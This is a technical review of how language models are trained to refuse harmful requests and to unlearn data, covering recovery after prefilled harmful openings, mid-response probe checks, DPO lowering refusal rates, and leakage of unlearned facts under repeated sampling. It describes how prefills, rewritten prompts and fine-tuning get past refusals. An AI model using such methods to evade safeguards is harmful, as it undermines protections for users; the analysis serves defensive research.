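$$\mu\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\big(1 - P(y_t \in R \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

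Here $Q$ is a distribution over harmful texts, which supplies the prefixes. $R$ is a set of recovery tokens, such as those that start an apology. The constant $\mu$ sets the penalty's strength, and $\gamma$, which is at most 1, can weaken it at later positions.

At a single prefix where the harm is already settled, the problem reduces to choosing next-token probabilities that favor $R$ without moving too far from the base model. Write $\beta = \mu\gamma^{t-1}$ for the strength of the penalty at that position. The best solution multiplies the base probability of every recovery token by $e^{\beta}$ and rescales all the probabilities to add to one. If $p_0$ is the base model's probability of a recovery token and $p$ is the new one, then

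$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \beta.$$

The penalty adds a constant to the log-odds of recovering. Adding 4.6 multiplies the odds by about 100, which raises a probability of 1% to about 50%. If the model had a 50% chance of recovering at each token, only about 3% of responses would go five tokens without a recovery token.

The result depends heavily on both the starting probability and the discount. The same shift raises a probability of 0.01% only to about 1%, and raising it to 50% would require a shift of 9.2. With $\mu = 4.6$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the shift raises a base probability of 1% to 5% at the hundredth token but leaves it at about 1% at the five-hundredth. With $\gamma = 1$, the shift is the same at any depth.

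Young turns this into a guarantee. If the base model gives recovery tokens at least some minimum probability after the prefixes in $Q$, the optimal model gives them at least the correspondingly shifted probability. The guarantee covers only prefixes that $Q$ produces, and a person can write a prefill that $Q$ would not produce. This limit can matter a lot in practice. Lyu and colleagues found that moving a 50-token span from the start of the response to the middle of a refusal raised failures from 9.0% to 22.3%.

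Producing a recovery token also does not guarantee that the model recovers. The word "I" can begin a refusal or the next sentence of a harmful story. To bound the probability of harm, the theory would also have to bound the probability that the model writes harmful text after the recovery token.

Young warns that deeper alignment requires more divergence from the base model, which may cause some loss of fluency or knowledge. At a prefix where the probability of recovery rises from 1% to 50%, the KL divergence from the base model is about 1.6. With $\gamma = 1$, a similar divergence can arise at each harmful position.

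This warning probably overstates how much ordinary use would suffer. The formula for the shift gives the penalty and the divergence equal weight at each prefix, but the full objective weights the penalty by how often $Q$ supplies the prefix and the divergence by how often the model writes it. If $Q$ supplies a prefix 100 times as often as the trained model writes it, the optimal shift is 100 times larger than the formula gives for the same $\mu$. A model could therefore change a great deal after harmful openings while its ordinary responses hardly diverge from the base model's. Shared parameters could still cause side effects, but those Qi and colleagues measured were small.

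Young reports no experiments with the penalty, and also raises the practical objection that refusing in the middle of a response can sometimes be worse than finishing it with some context. For example, a half-finished answer about a drug overdose might leave out what to do next.

### Staying in a refusal and getting back to one

*Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (Kao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines how deep in a response training should place refusals. The paper treats the model as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. For a language model, the state is the text in its context window. The paper calls a model safely aligned if its probability of producing harmful content is at most some small $\varepsilon$ for every prompt, a demanding guarantee about the whole response.

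Their analysis assumes that refusal is absorbing, meaning that once the text contains a refusal, the model never stops refusing. Their main theorem covers a chain in which the model can initially leave a refusal, and it gives a number of training steps sufficient to bring the probability of leaving below a chosen tolerance. In their worked example, a refusing model initially continues to refuse with probability 0.7, and 65 steps are enough to bring the probability of leaving below 0.01.

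The arithmetic behind the 65 steps is questionable. Each step adds a shrinking amount to the probability of staying in the refusal, but by the sixth step the formula gives 1.04, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Kao and colleagues acknowledge that the values can leave the permitted range and rescale them in their numerical experiments. The theorem's step count is based on when the updates have almost stopped, which need not be when the probability is close to 1.

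For a prefilled response, the probability of moving into a refusal from somewhere else matters more. In the example, that probability is 0.2 per step, and the training doesn't change it. The theorem is therefore about staying in a refusal, which doesn't help a model that starts outside one. Real models also don't always stay in a refusal. The base Llama-2 model gave harmful responses even after it was forced to write "I cannot". Software can make the assumption that a model stays in a refusal true by ending the response as soon as a refusal appears.

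### Pushing the model away from its base

Bach and colleagues lower the probability of tokens that the base model favors more than the safety-trained model does, rather than training on recoveries. They regard these tokens as signs of incomplete safety training.

They first tested this during decoding. At each step, both models score the possible next tokens. When the base model favors a token more than the other model does, the method lowers that token's score in proportion to the gap. With four-token prefills, the rate of harmful responses from Llama-3.1-8B fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on general tests changed by less than two points. But the method requires running two models at once.

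The training version builds the change into a single model. For harmful examples, it selects the 100 tokens with the largest gaps and penalises the squares of their raw scores. It also trains the model to imitate a teacher whose scores are 1.2 times those of the safety-trained model minus 0.2 times those of the base model. This moves the teacher's scores 20% further from the base model's than safety training did, in the same direction.

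| Model | Harmful responses before | Harmful responses after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

These tests used longer prefills than the four-token experiment. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by no more than a point. The improvement is large, but Qwen-2.5-7B's rate of 44.3% is still not safe. Bach and colleagues compare the two methods directly only on Llama-2-7B. On that model, the recovery training of Qi and colleagues reached 0.8%, just 0.3 percentage points worse, which gives little reason to prefer the more complicated method.

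It's also unclear why the method works, since suppressing commas and common words is unlikely to prevent harm. More likely, moving further from the base model amplifies everything that safety training changed, including the tendency to refuse. If so, the specific tokens on the list matter less than the move away from the base model. This would also explain the uneven results, since a model whose safety training had little effect after a harmful opening has less to amplify.

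The method reduced Qwen3-8B's harmful responses from 369 to 63 out of 384 prefilled requests. Before the training, 9 of the 15 safe responses included explicit reasoning about safety, compared with 196 of 321 afterwards. Bach and colleagues interpret this as deliberation that prevents harm. The counts are compatible with that interpretation but don't establish that the reasoning caused the refusals.

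### Checking the response partway through

Zhang and colleagues add a check while the model writes, without changing its weights. Special markers show a chat model where each turn in a conversation begins, and refusal training mostly teaches it to refuse right after the marker that opens its own turn. At regular intervals, the software makes a temporary copy of the unfinished response, adds that marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the response and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the model continues the original response.

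The marker returns the model to the kind of position where safety training had many loss terms. This method changes the prefix to resemble those covered by safety training, whereas recovery training extends the loss to new prefixes. With the check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. The method depends on how strong the original safety training was, and it worked less well on a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which refuses less reliably to begin with.

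A second version works without the extra text. It passes the network's internal activations at the inserted marker to a probe, a simple linear classifier trained to separate harmful from harmless responses. The activations became easier to separate as the harmful text got longer, even though the models had almost stopped refusing by then. The activations contained more information about the harm at 500 tokens than at the start, but ordinary decoding made little use of it.

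The comparison on Gemma-2-9B includes three other checks. In the self-check, the model answers a question about whether its response so far is harmful. The other two, Meta's Llama Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian, are separate classifiers. The second column gives refusals on AdvBench after 500 harmful tokens. The last two columns give false refusals on MMLU's exam questions and on XSTest, a set of harmless requests with alarming keywords.

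| Method | Refusals after 500 harmful tokens | False refusals, MMLU | False refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 0.4% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 0.3% | 12.8% |
| Self-check | 99.2% | 3.4% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 94.6% | 13.2% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 99.6% | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| Inserted marker, 20 tokens of text | 90.8% | 0.6% | 6.2% |
| Inserted marker, probe | 100.0% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

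Every check beat recovery training at this depth. This isn't very surprising, because the recovery-trained model has to interrupt its own text, while a check only has to classify text that is already plainly harmful. The checks differ more in their false refusals. Llama Guard flagged 13.2% of the exam questions, which would make it unusable for a tutoring service.

The untreated model already refused 14.0% of the XSTest requests, and an added check can't undo those refusals. The probe's 0.4%, like the figures for the other checks, therefore seems to count only the flags that the check itself raised. A user would also encounter the model's own refusals.

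The probe may have achieved its perfect score on harmful text partly by recognizing the style of the model that wrote it. Although the test used new requests, the same misaligned GPT model wrote both the test openings and the probe's harmful training examples, while the harmless examples came from other sources. Style is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the probe also reduced the average success of automated prompt attacks from more than 50% to 2%, and in those attacks Gemma wrote the harmful text itself. The attacks targeted only Gemma, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would withstand attacks designed to evade it.

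Errors also accumulate when checks are frequent. A response of 1,000 tokens with a check every 25 tokens gets 40 checks. If each check had an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging harmless text, about 18% of harmless responses would end early. The probe's low false refusal rates suggest that its errors are rarer than that or tend to occur in the same responses.

The probe can run often because it reuses the model's stored computations and adds only about 25 milliseconds per check, regardless of response length. A separate 8-billion-parameter classifier took nearly 500 milliseconds on a 10,000-token response. Fine-tuning also weakened the probe less than it weakened recovery training. After 1,000 steps on harmless data, the probe still caught over 99% of 100-token prefills. But any periodic check lets some text through before it detects harm, so with a check every 100 tokens, a user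 may already have read a short recipe.

### Do prefilled failures count against ordinary use?

If a sequence-level guarantee covers only responses the model writes from the beginning, a failure after a prefilled opening doesn't contradict it, because the model might almost never write that opening itself.

A prefilled test does give a lower bound on the ordinary risk, though. For any opening $s$,

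$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid x) \ge P(s \mid x)\,\Pr(\text{harm} \mid x, s).$$

If a model writes a particular five-token opening once in a million responses and is harmful 42% of the time after it, that opening adds about 0.0000004 to the probability of a harmful response. The total risk is the sum over all openings that lead to harm, and there are far too many to test individually. Estimating the risk in ordinary use therefore requires responses sampled without prefilling. Prefilling is better for measuring how harmful the model's responses become if something else causes it to start a harmful one.

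Misleading prompts can do so, and a model that recovers from prefills may still fail to resist them. Zhang and colleagues tested Gemma against an automated attack that rewrites the prompt. The recovery-trained model failed 94% of the time, slightly more than the untreated model's 92%. Such a prompt changes the start of every later prefix, so the model may never reach a text that looks like its recovery examples. A guarantee that covers many openings but only plainly worded requests would not cover this case.

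The definition of harm also has to change for prefilled responses. Under Nazeri and colleagues' rule that no continuation makes a harmful text harmless, a response that begins with 500 tokens of harmful prefill fails whatever the model does next. But the caller already had those tokens, so a fair test of prefilling should count only the harm that the model adds. In an ordinary response, the model writes the harmful tokens itself, and a refusal after 500 of them comes too late. Ordinary users are protected only if the model recovers within the first few tokens, so recovery deep into a response matters mainly when someone else wrote the opening.

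A company that runs its own model can also block prefilled openings at the interface. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* used to recommend prefilling to developers, for example to enforce an output format or keep the model in character. Anthropic withdrew the technique starting with the Claude 4.6 models. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, Databricks forum user cormierjohn reports that a prefilled request to Claude Opus 4.7 fails with a message that the model "does not support assistant message prefill". The message doesn't include a reason, so safety may not have been the motive. Either way, a guarantee for these models no longer has to cover openings that a caller writes.

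The rule requires the conversation to end with a user's message, so it covers only the response that the model is about to write. Earlier turns remain part of the prompt, and a guarantee would have to account for them there. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe a further restriction on some of this history. For accounts created since August 31, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 rejects a request that returns a block of the model's earlier reasoning if the messages before that block have been changed.

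Providers of open weights have no interface to restrict. Anyone who runs the model controls the entire prefix and the decoding rule, and can switch off a mid-response check, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The only protection left is what training has put into the weights. Recovery training provides this kind of protection, but in the Gemma test, 50 steps of harmless fine-tuning removed most of its effect.

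## Where does the probability go when a text is pushed down?

Recovery training makes good continuations more likely. Developers also train models to make unwanted texts less likely, such as a private fact or a harmful answer. Because probabilities sum to one, the probability removed from an unwanted text must go to other texts, and a training loss that covers only the unwanted text doesn't determine which ones.

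Suppose a model has memorized a private fact. When a user asks about it, the model gives the memorized answer with probability 0.60, a paraphrase with probability 0.30, an unrelated answer with probability 0.05 and a refusal with probability 0.05, so the fact leaks with probability 0.90. A developer then reduces the probability of the memorized answer to zero, and the other three probabilities keep their relative sizes. Dividing each by 0.40 makes them sum to one again, which raises the paraphrase to 0.75 and the other two to 0.125 each. The probability of a leak has fallen only from 0.90 to 0.75, but a loss computed from the memorized answer alone would indicate complete success.

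### Three losses and one path

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by minimizing $\log P(y \mid x)$, the log-probability of the unwanted response $y$. This value has no lower bound, so training keeps lowering it no matter how unlikely the response already is.

Unlikelihood training minimizes $-\log(1-p)$ for each unwanted token, where $p$ is the token's probability. As $p$ falls to zero, the loss does too, and the downward push on the token weakens.

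*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a third loss, NPO, to prevent the collapse that gradient ascent can cause:

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

Here $P_0$ is the model before unlearning, and $\beta$ sets how soon the push weakens. NPO starts out like gradient ascent. With $\beta = 0.1$, its push drops to half its initial strength once the response is about 59,000 times less likely than under $P_0$.

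These losses differ in how strongly they lower the target's probability and when they stop, but not necessarily in where that probability goes. If each of the four answers in the example is treated as a single choice with its own adjustable score, a small training step under any of the three losses lowers the target's score and raises every other score in proportion to that answer's current probability. The score of the paraphrase, which has probability 0.30, therefore rises six times as much as that of the refusal, which has probability 0.05.

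| | Before | Target removed, rest rescaled | Target trained down to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized answer | 0.60 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Paraphrase | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Unrelated answer | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| Refusal | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| Probability of a leak | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

Training the target down in small steps makes the leak more likely than it was before, and the refusal less likely.

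Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. For models with a separate score for each output, they prove that a downward step on one output always lowers that output's probability and always raises that of the most probable other output. They also describe effects that are not guaranteed. Likely outputs tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it, and the squeezing tends to be stronger when the penalized output was already unlikely.

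For example, suppose the developer penalizes the unrelated answer instead, with one step of size 1. Its probability falls from 0.05 to 0.012. The paraphrase also falls, to 0.26, and the refusal to 0.033, although the developer penalized neither. The memorized answer rises from 0.60 to 0.70, a gain about two and a half times as large as the unrelated answer's loss.

This may explain why every response Ren and Sutherland tracked became less likely during preference training on stored responses. They argue that the probability moved to whatever was already most likely, which might also explain why models trained this way repeat phrases. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that downward pushes occur in unlearning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and *SPS* (2026) reports this squeezing in reinforcement learning too.

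In a real network, the answers share parameters, so pushing down the memorized answer may also lower the probability of the paraphrase. Only measurement can show whether this effect outweighs the squeezing.

### Penalizing repetition

The first well-known use of unlikelihood training was to stop language models from repeating themselves, a milder target than private facts. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles and compared two versions of the loss.

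The token-level version adds a penalty to ordinary training:

$$-\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1-P(c \mid x_{<t})\big).$$

The set $C_t$ contains every word that has already occurred in the text, except the correct next word, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. The prefixes $x_{<t}$ come from the training articles.

For the sequence-level version, the model first writes a 100-word continuation of its own. The loss then penalizes each word $x_t$ in it that belongs to a repeated phrase:

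$$-\log\big(1-P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big).$$

Despite its name, this is still a sum of token terms. The important change is that the model now writes the prefixes itself.

| Training | Repeated four-word phrases in the model's text | Next-word predictions that repeat a recent word |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 62.7% |
| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 57.7% |
| Sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 60.9% |
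| Both | 5.8% | 55.9% |
| Human text | 0.6% | 48.7% |

The first column comes from greedy continuations and the second from predictions on human-written prefixes. Each penalty did better on the kind of prefix it was trained on. The token-level penalty improved single predictions more, but it left twice as much repetition in the model's own text as the sequence-level penalty, which needed only 1,500 updates.

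Repetition is unusually easy to target in training because software can detect it by comparing words. Even so, the trained model still repeated a sentence pattern while varying the wording. In one sports article, the ordinary model wrote a string of sentences saying a player "was named" to a team on some date. The model trained with both penalties wrote two such sentences in a row with different details, and its repetition score was only 6.4%.

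### Preferring one refusal to another

DPO pushes one response in each pair up and the other down, which ought to give the lost probability somewhere to go. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a dispreferred response $y^-$, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P(y^+ \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(y^- \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the model before this training, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

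The loss depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. Suppose both responses start with a probability of 0.20. In one model, the preferred response rises to 0.90 and the other falls to 0.009. In a second model, the preferred response falls to 0.02 and the other to 0.0002. The preferred response is 100 times as likely as the other in both models, so they have the same loss. But the second model puts 98% of its probability on responses outside the pair.

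Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for such a fall in the preferred response's probability. They consider it benign if the probability goes to equally good responses and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Both kinds appeared when they trained small models on a single prompt with one-token answers. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were other forms of the same word, such as lowercase "yes". Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

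The "No" result suggests that likelihood displacement and the squeezing effect are different, although *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats them as the same thing. "No" was by far the most likely token, at 0.85, so squeezing with separate scores should have raised its probability.

Razin and colleagues trace the fall to similarity between the two answers. A language model represents the prefix as one vector, the hidden embedding, and each possible next token as another. A token's score is the inner product of its vector and the prefix vector. For one-token answers, DPO moves the prefix vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's. If those two are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and moving in the remaining direction may raise some other token's score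 more than the preferred token's.

A two-dimensional example shows this. Suppose the token vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −0.5) for "Yes". Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (0, −1). Moving the prefix vector four units in that direction leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers the score of "Never" by 4 and raises the score of "Yes" by 2. If the three tokens started with probabilities of 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15, "No" falls to 0.42 and "Yes" rises to 0.58. The probability of "No" relative to "Never" has increased, but "Yes" is now the most likely token.

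The same thing can happen in safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe request from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most such requests. They marked refusals as preferred over other responses and used a reward model to break ties. Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the requests. After DPO on these pairs, Llama's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts.

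This training was meant only to make the models refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result. When both responses in a training pair are refusals, the loss has no term for compliance, and in these models much of the displaced probability went to compliant responses.

### Finding the pairs that cause displacement

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score. Let $a$ be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over the prefixes of the preferred response, and $b$ the same sum for the dispreferred one. The score is

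$$a \cdot b - a \cdot a.$$

They trained models on groups of 512 response pairs, with a different score for each group. In the main tests, groups with higher scores always had larger drops in the probability of their preferred responses. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the size of the drop.

Their remedy was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Adding an ordinary likelihood term for the preferred response also prevented the drop, though filtering produced more refusals.

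Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is a major drawback. Dropping pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals might capture much of the benefit, because these pairs tended to have the highest scores and training on either kind alone lowered refusal rates. This rule is simpler, since it requires labeling refusals but not computing any embeddings.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, reach a similar formula by a more general route. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. After one small DPO step, the log-probabilities change by approximately

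$$\Delta^+ = C\,(g^+\!\cdot g^+ - g^+\!\cdot g^-), \qquad \Delta^- = C\,(g^+\!\cdot g^- - g^-\!\cdot g^-),$$

where $C$ is a positive number. The first bracket has the same form as the CHES score with its sign reversed, with gradients in place of summed embeddings. Yuan and colleagues call the coupling gradient entanglement. With $C = 1$, it can produce three outcomes:

| $g^+\!\cdot g^+$ | $g^-\!\cdot g^-$ | $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ | Preferred response | Dispreferred response |
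|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 1 | +3 | −8 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

The gap between the responses grows in every row, so the loss improves. In the second row, both responses become less likely. The third row shows a different danger for safety training, because the harmful response becomes more likely. When Yuan and colleagues trained models to write summaries, the probabilities of both responses rose in some runs and fell in others. They often found a larger gradient for the dispreferred response, which makes both probabilities fall.

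Other proposed remedies change the loss. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push on dispreferred responses that are already very unlikely, where squeezing is worst. This probably wouldn't have preserved Llama's refusals, since the model had just sampled those responses itself, so they were unlikely to be rare. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for losses that don't drive the probabilities of both preferred and dispreferred responses toward zero.

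Dropping the downward push could also do harm. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that, late in training, this push shaped the model's behavior on data unlike its training set. This may partly explain why DPO generalizes better than training on good responses alone. Displacement matters most where few responses are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links it to DPO's tendency to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning, where most alternatives to a correct answer are wrong.

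### Unlearning one wording of a fact

Real unlearning has produced a result much like the worked example at the start of this section. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, tested unlearning on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. One memorized answer stated that an author writes in English to reach a global audience. NPO cut the probability of this answer from 0.98 to 0.06. The model instead answered "She mainly writes in English," which reduced the word overlap with the memorized answer to 0.20.

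Gradient ascent did even better on these measures, scoring zero. But the model answered with nothing but the word "always", even when asked which city the Acropolis is in.

A model that had never read about the author might also guess English, and some of Li and colleagues' other examples only repeat details from the question. A more convincing example is the book title "The Village That Vanished", which the model still named exactly after NPO, although the overlap score for that answer was only 0.36.

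Li and colleagues sampled answers from the original model, grouped them by likelihood and tracked their probability during unlearning. Gradient ascent and NPO both at first raised the probability of the most likely group while lowering the target's. Gradient ascent later damaged the model so badly that this group's probability fell too, but under NPO it stayed high. So squeezing can occur despite shared parameters.

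They also report that the most likely answers were closest in meaning to the target, and that answers after NPO were closer to the target than answers from a model retrained without the data. These results depend on a language model judge whose instructions are contradictory, because they define the top similarity score as both successful unlearning and identical meaning. The tracked probabilities don't have this problem.

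Li and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which push down more than the memorized answer. The token-level remedy replaces the single unwanted token at each position with a mixture $q_t$ of that token and the model's own top choices there, then minimizes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} q_t(v)\,\log P(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The sequence-level remedy samples whole answers from the model and adds them to the texts to unlearn.

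The token-level remedy still has loss terms only at prefixes of the memorized answer, so if a paraphrase starts with a different word, no terms apply after that word. The sequence-level remedy adds terms at the prefixes of sampled answers. In the worked example, it would soon sample the paraphrase, which comes up three times in ten. It would also occasionally sample a refusal, and training would push that down too unless someone filtered the samples.

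The table gives results for unlearning 5% of the TOFU data in Llama models of three sizes. The score combines forgetting with remaining ability, and a higher score is better.

| Method | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Token-level remedy | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Sequence-level remedy | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Retrained without the data | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The sequence-level remedy beat NPO at all three sizes, and the token-level remedy beat it at two. With 10% of the data to unlearn, the sequence-level remedy's advantage over NPO shrank to between 0.01 and 0.03.

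On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, NPO and both remedies reduced accuracy from 64% to 26% or 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They differed more in their effect on general knowledge, where the model's score fell from 58% to 44% after NPO, 52% after the token-level remedy and 54% after the sequence-level one. A multiple-choice test can't measure whether the model would still explain the biology in its own words.

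The sample answers are less encouraging than the scores. When asked which language the author writes in, the model with the token-level remedy named "the Taiwanese dialect", which is false. The model with the sequence-level remedy produced a long, garbled sentence that named no language. Both answers avoid the leak, but neither is a refusal, and a confident falsehood about a real person could also do harm.

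### Learning to read a text without writing it

Developers could avoid some of these problems by never training the model to produce the unwanted text. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, propose a method called SLUNG, short for Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate. A label $l_i$ marks each token of a training document as risky (1) or not (0), and the loss treats the two kinds differently:

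$$-\sum_i \Big[(1-l_i)\,\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + l_i\, f(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big].$$

The masked version sets $f$ to zero, so risky tokens have no loss term, while the unlikelihood version penalizes them by setting $f$ to $\log(1-P(x_i \mid x_{<i}))$. In both versions, the risky tokens stay in the prefix, so the model still has to use them as context to predict the safe text that follows.

Wang and colleagues first tested this on toxic language. They trained OLMo 1B on another 4 billion tokens, about 5% of them from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. Compared with ordinary training on the same data, both versions made toxic comments easier to detect from the model's internal activations and led the model to write less toxic text.

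This is modest evidence that the method covers more than the labeled wordings. One classifier chose the risky sentences for training, and a different one scored whatever the model wrote. But the test used only one greedy continuation for each of 2,000 prompts, so it would miss toxic responses that appear only under sampling.

A second test used the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset, with their names as the risky tokens. Wang and colleagues trained OLMo 1B on the answers and then asked it the questions.

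| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| SLUNG, masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| SLUNG, unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model used names so often because it copied them from the questions. The masked version nearly eliminated names without penalizing them, probably because the loss still raised the probability of the other words that can start an answer, which left less for names. If so, raising the alternatives had most of the effect of an explicit penalty.

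The test is weak on paraphrase because it counts only first and last names. An answer that starts with "She" and then gives the author's genre passes. Wang and colleagues want the model to keep the facts, so this isn't a failure by their standard. But they also present the names as a stand-in for copyrighted material, and the results are less reassuring for that purpose. When asked about a crime writer's reviews, the model trained with the unlikelihood version reproduced 14 consecutive words of the training text. Those words had no risk label, so the loss had trained the model to write them.

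SLUNG therefore gives good control over listed tokens, but to keep a fact secret, a developer would have to label every token that helps convey it. Safety training may not carry over even to identical wording. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) shows that a model's safety behavior can change when the same text is split into different tokens.

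## Does unlearned material return under repeated sampling?

After unlearning, a model may still assign the unwanted answer a substantial probability, even if greedy decoding never produces it. Suppose a model answers a question with the right name 60% of the time and with one particular wrong name otherwise, and unlearning lowers the probability of the right name to 45%. Greedy decoding always leaked the name before unlearning and never does afterward, but sampling still leaks it in 45% of responses, and ten samples will almost certainly include it.

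### Three benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from three benchmarks. TOFU contains profiles of 200 authors that GPT-4 invented, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget some of the authors, often 20, which gives 400 test questions. They can also train a second model on only the remaining authors. Because the authors are fictional, this second model has never seen the facts about the others, so its answers show how a model without those facts would respond.

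MUSE uses real news articles and books, and tests whether a model recites them and whether it can answer questions about them. Its news part has 100 questions about BBC articles published after August 2023, each answered in a few keywords. Here too, there is a retrained model to compare with. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, 1,273 of them in biology. Models learn this material during pretraining, so there is no retrained model for WMDP.

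Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leak@k* that the standard evaluations on all three benchmarks rely almost entirely on greedy decoding, which can miss answers that a model still gives under repeated sampling. For example, one TOFU question asks for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv. With temperature and top-p both at 0.2, which is close to greedy decoding, a model unlearned with NPO answered "Amos Golan", the same wrong name as the retrained model. With top-p raised to 1, at least one of 128 samples gave the correct name, Moshe Ben-David.

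### Bounds from many samples

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, sample many responses to each question and calculate an upper bound on the true leakage. Suppose each response either leaks or doesn't, and $S$ of $n$ responses leak. With confidence $1-\alpha$, the probability that the next response leaks is at most the $1-\alpha$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $S+1$ and $n-S$. For example, if 10 of 1,000 responses leak, the bound at 95% confidence is about 1.7%.

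A second bound covers graded scores, such as ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. It takes the share of samples that score above a chosen threshold and adds a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

Scholten and colleagues drew 1,024 samples for individual TOFU questions. With that many samples, the margin at 95% confidence is 3.8 percentage points, so the bound can't fall below 3.8% even if no sample leaks. The first bound is far more useful for rare leaks, because reducing this margin to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million samples.

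They also bound the mean and the standard deviation of the leakage score. For quick checks during development, they propose a single number, the mean plus twice the standard deviation. When leaks are all or nothing, this number can be higher for a question that leaks less often. A question that leaks in half of the samples scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, while one that leaks every time scores 1.

One test used a Llama-2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. The model appeared to have forgotten the material under greedy decoding, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound on the leak rate under sampling was above 10%. The measured rates were somewhat lower than the bounds. The average toxicity of three small language models' responses to harmful requests was also higher under sampling than under greedy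 decoding.

Reisizadeh and colleagues object that this evaluation measures leakage per response and so doesn't capture what happens when someone keeps asking. That is true of the averages, but a bound $M$ on the probability that one response leaks also gives a bound of $1-(1-M)^k$ on the probability that at least one of $k$ independent responses does. The 1.7% bound in the example becomes 89% over 128 responses. The results had not been reported for repeated sampling, although the bound could already be used to do so.

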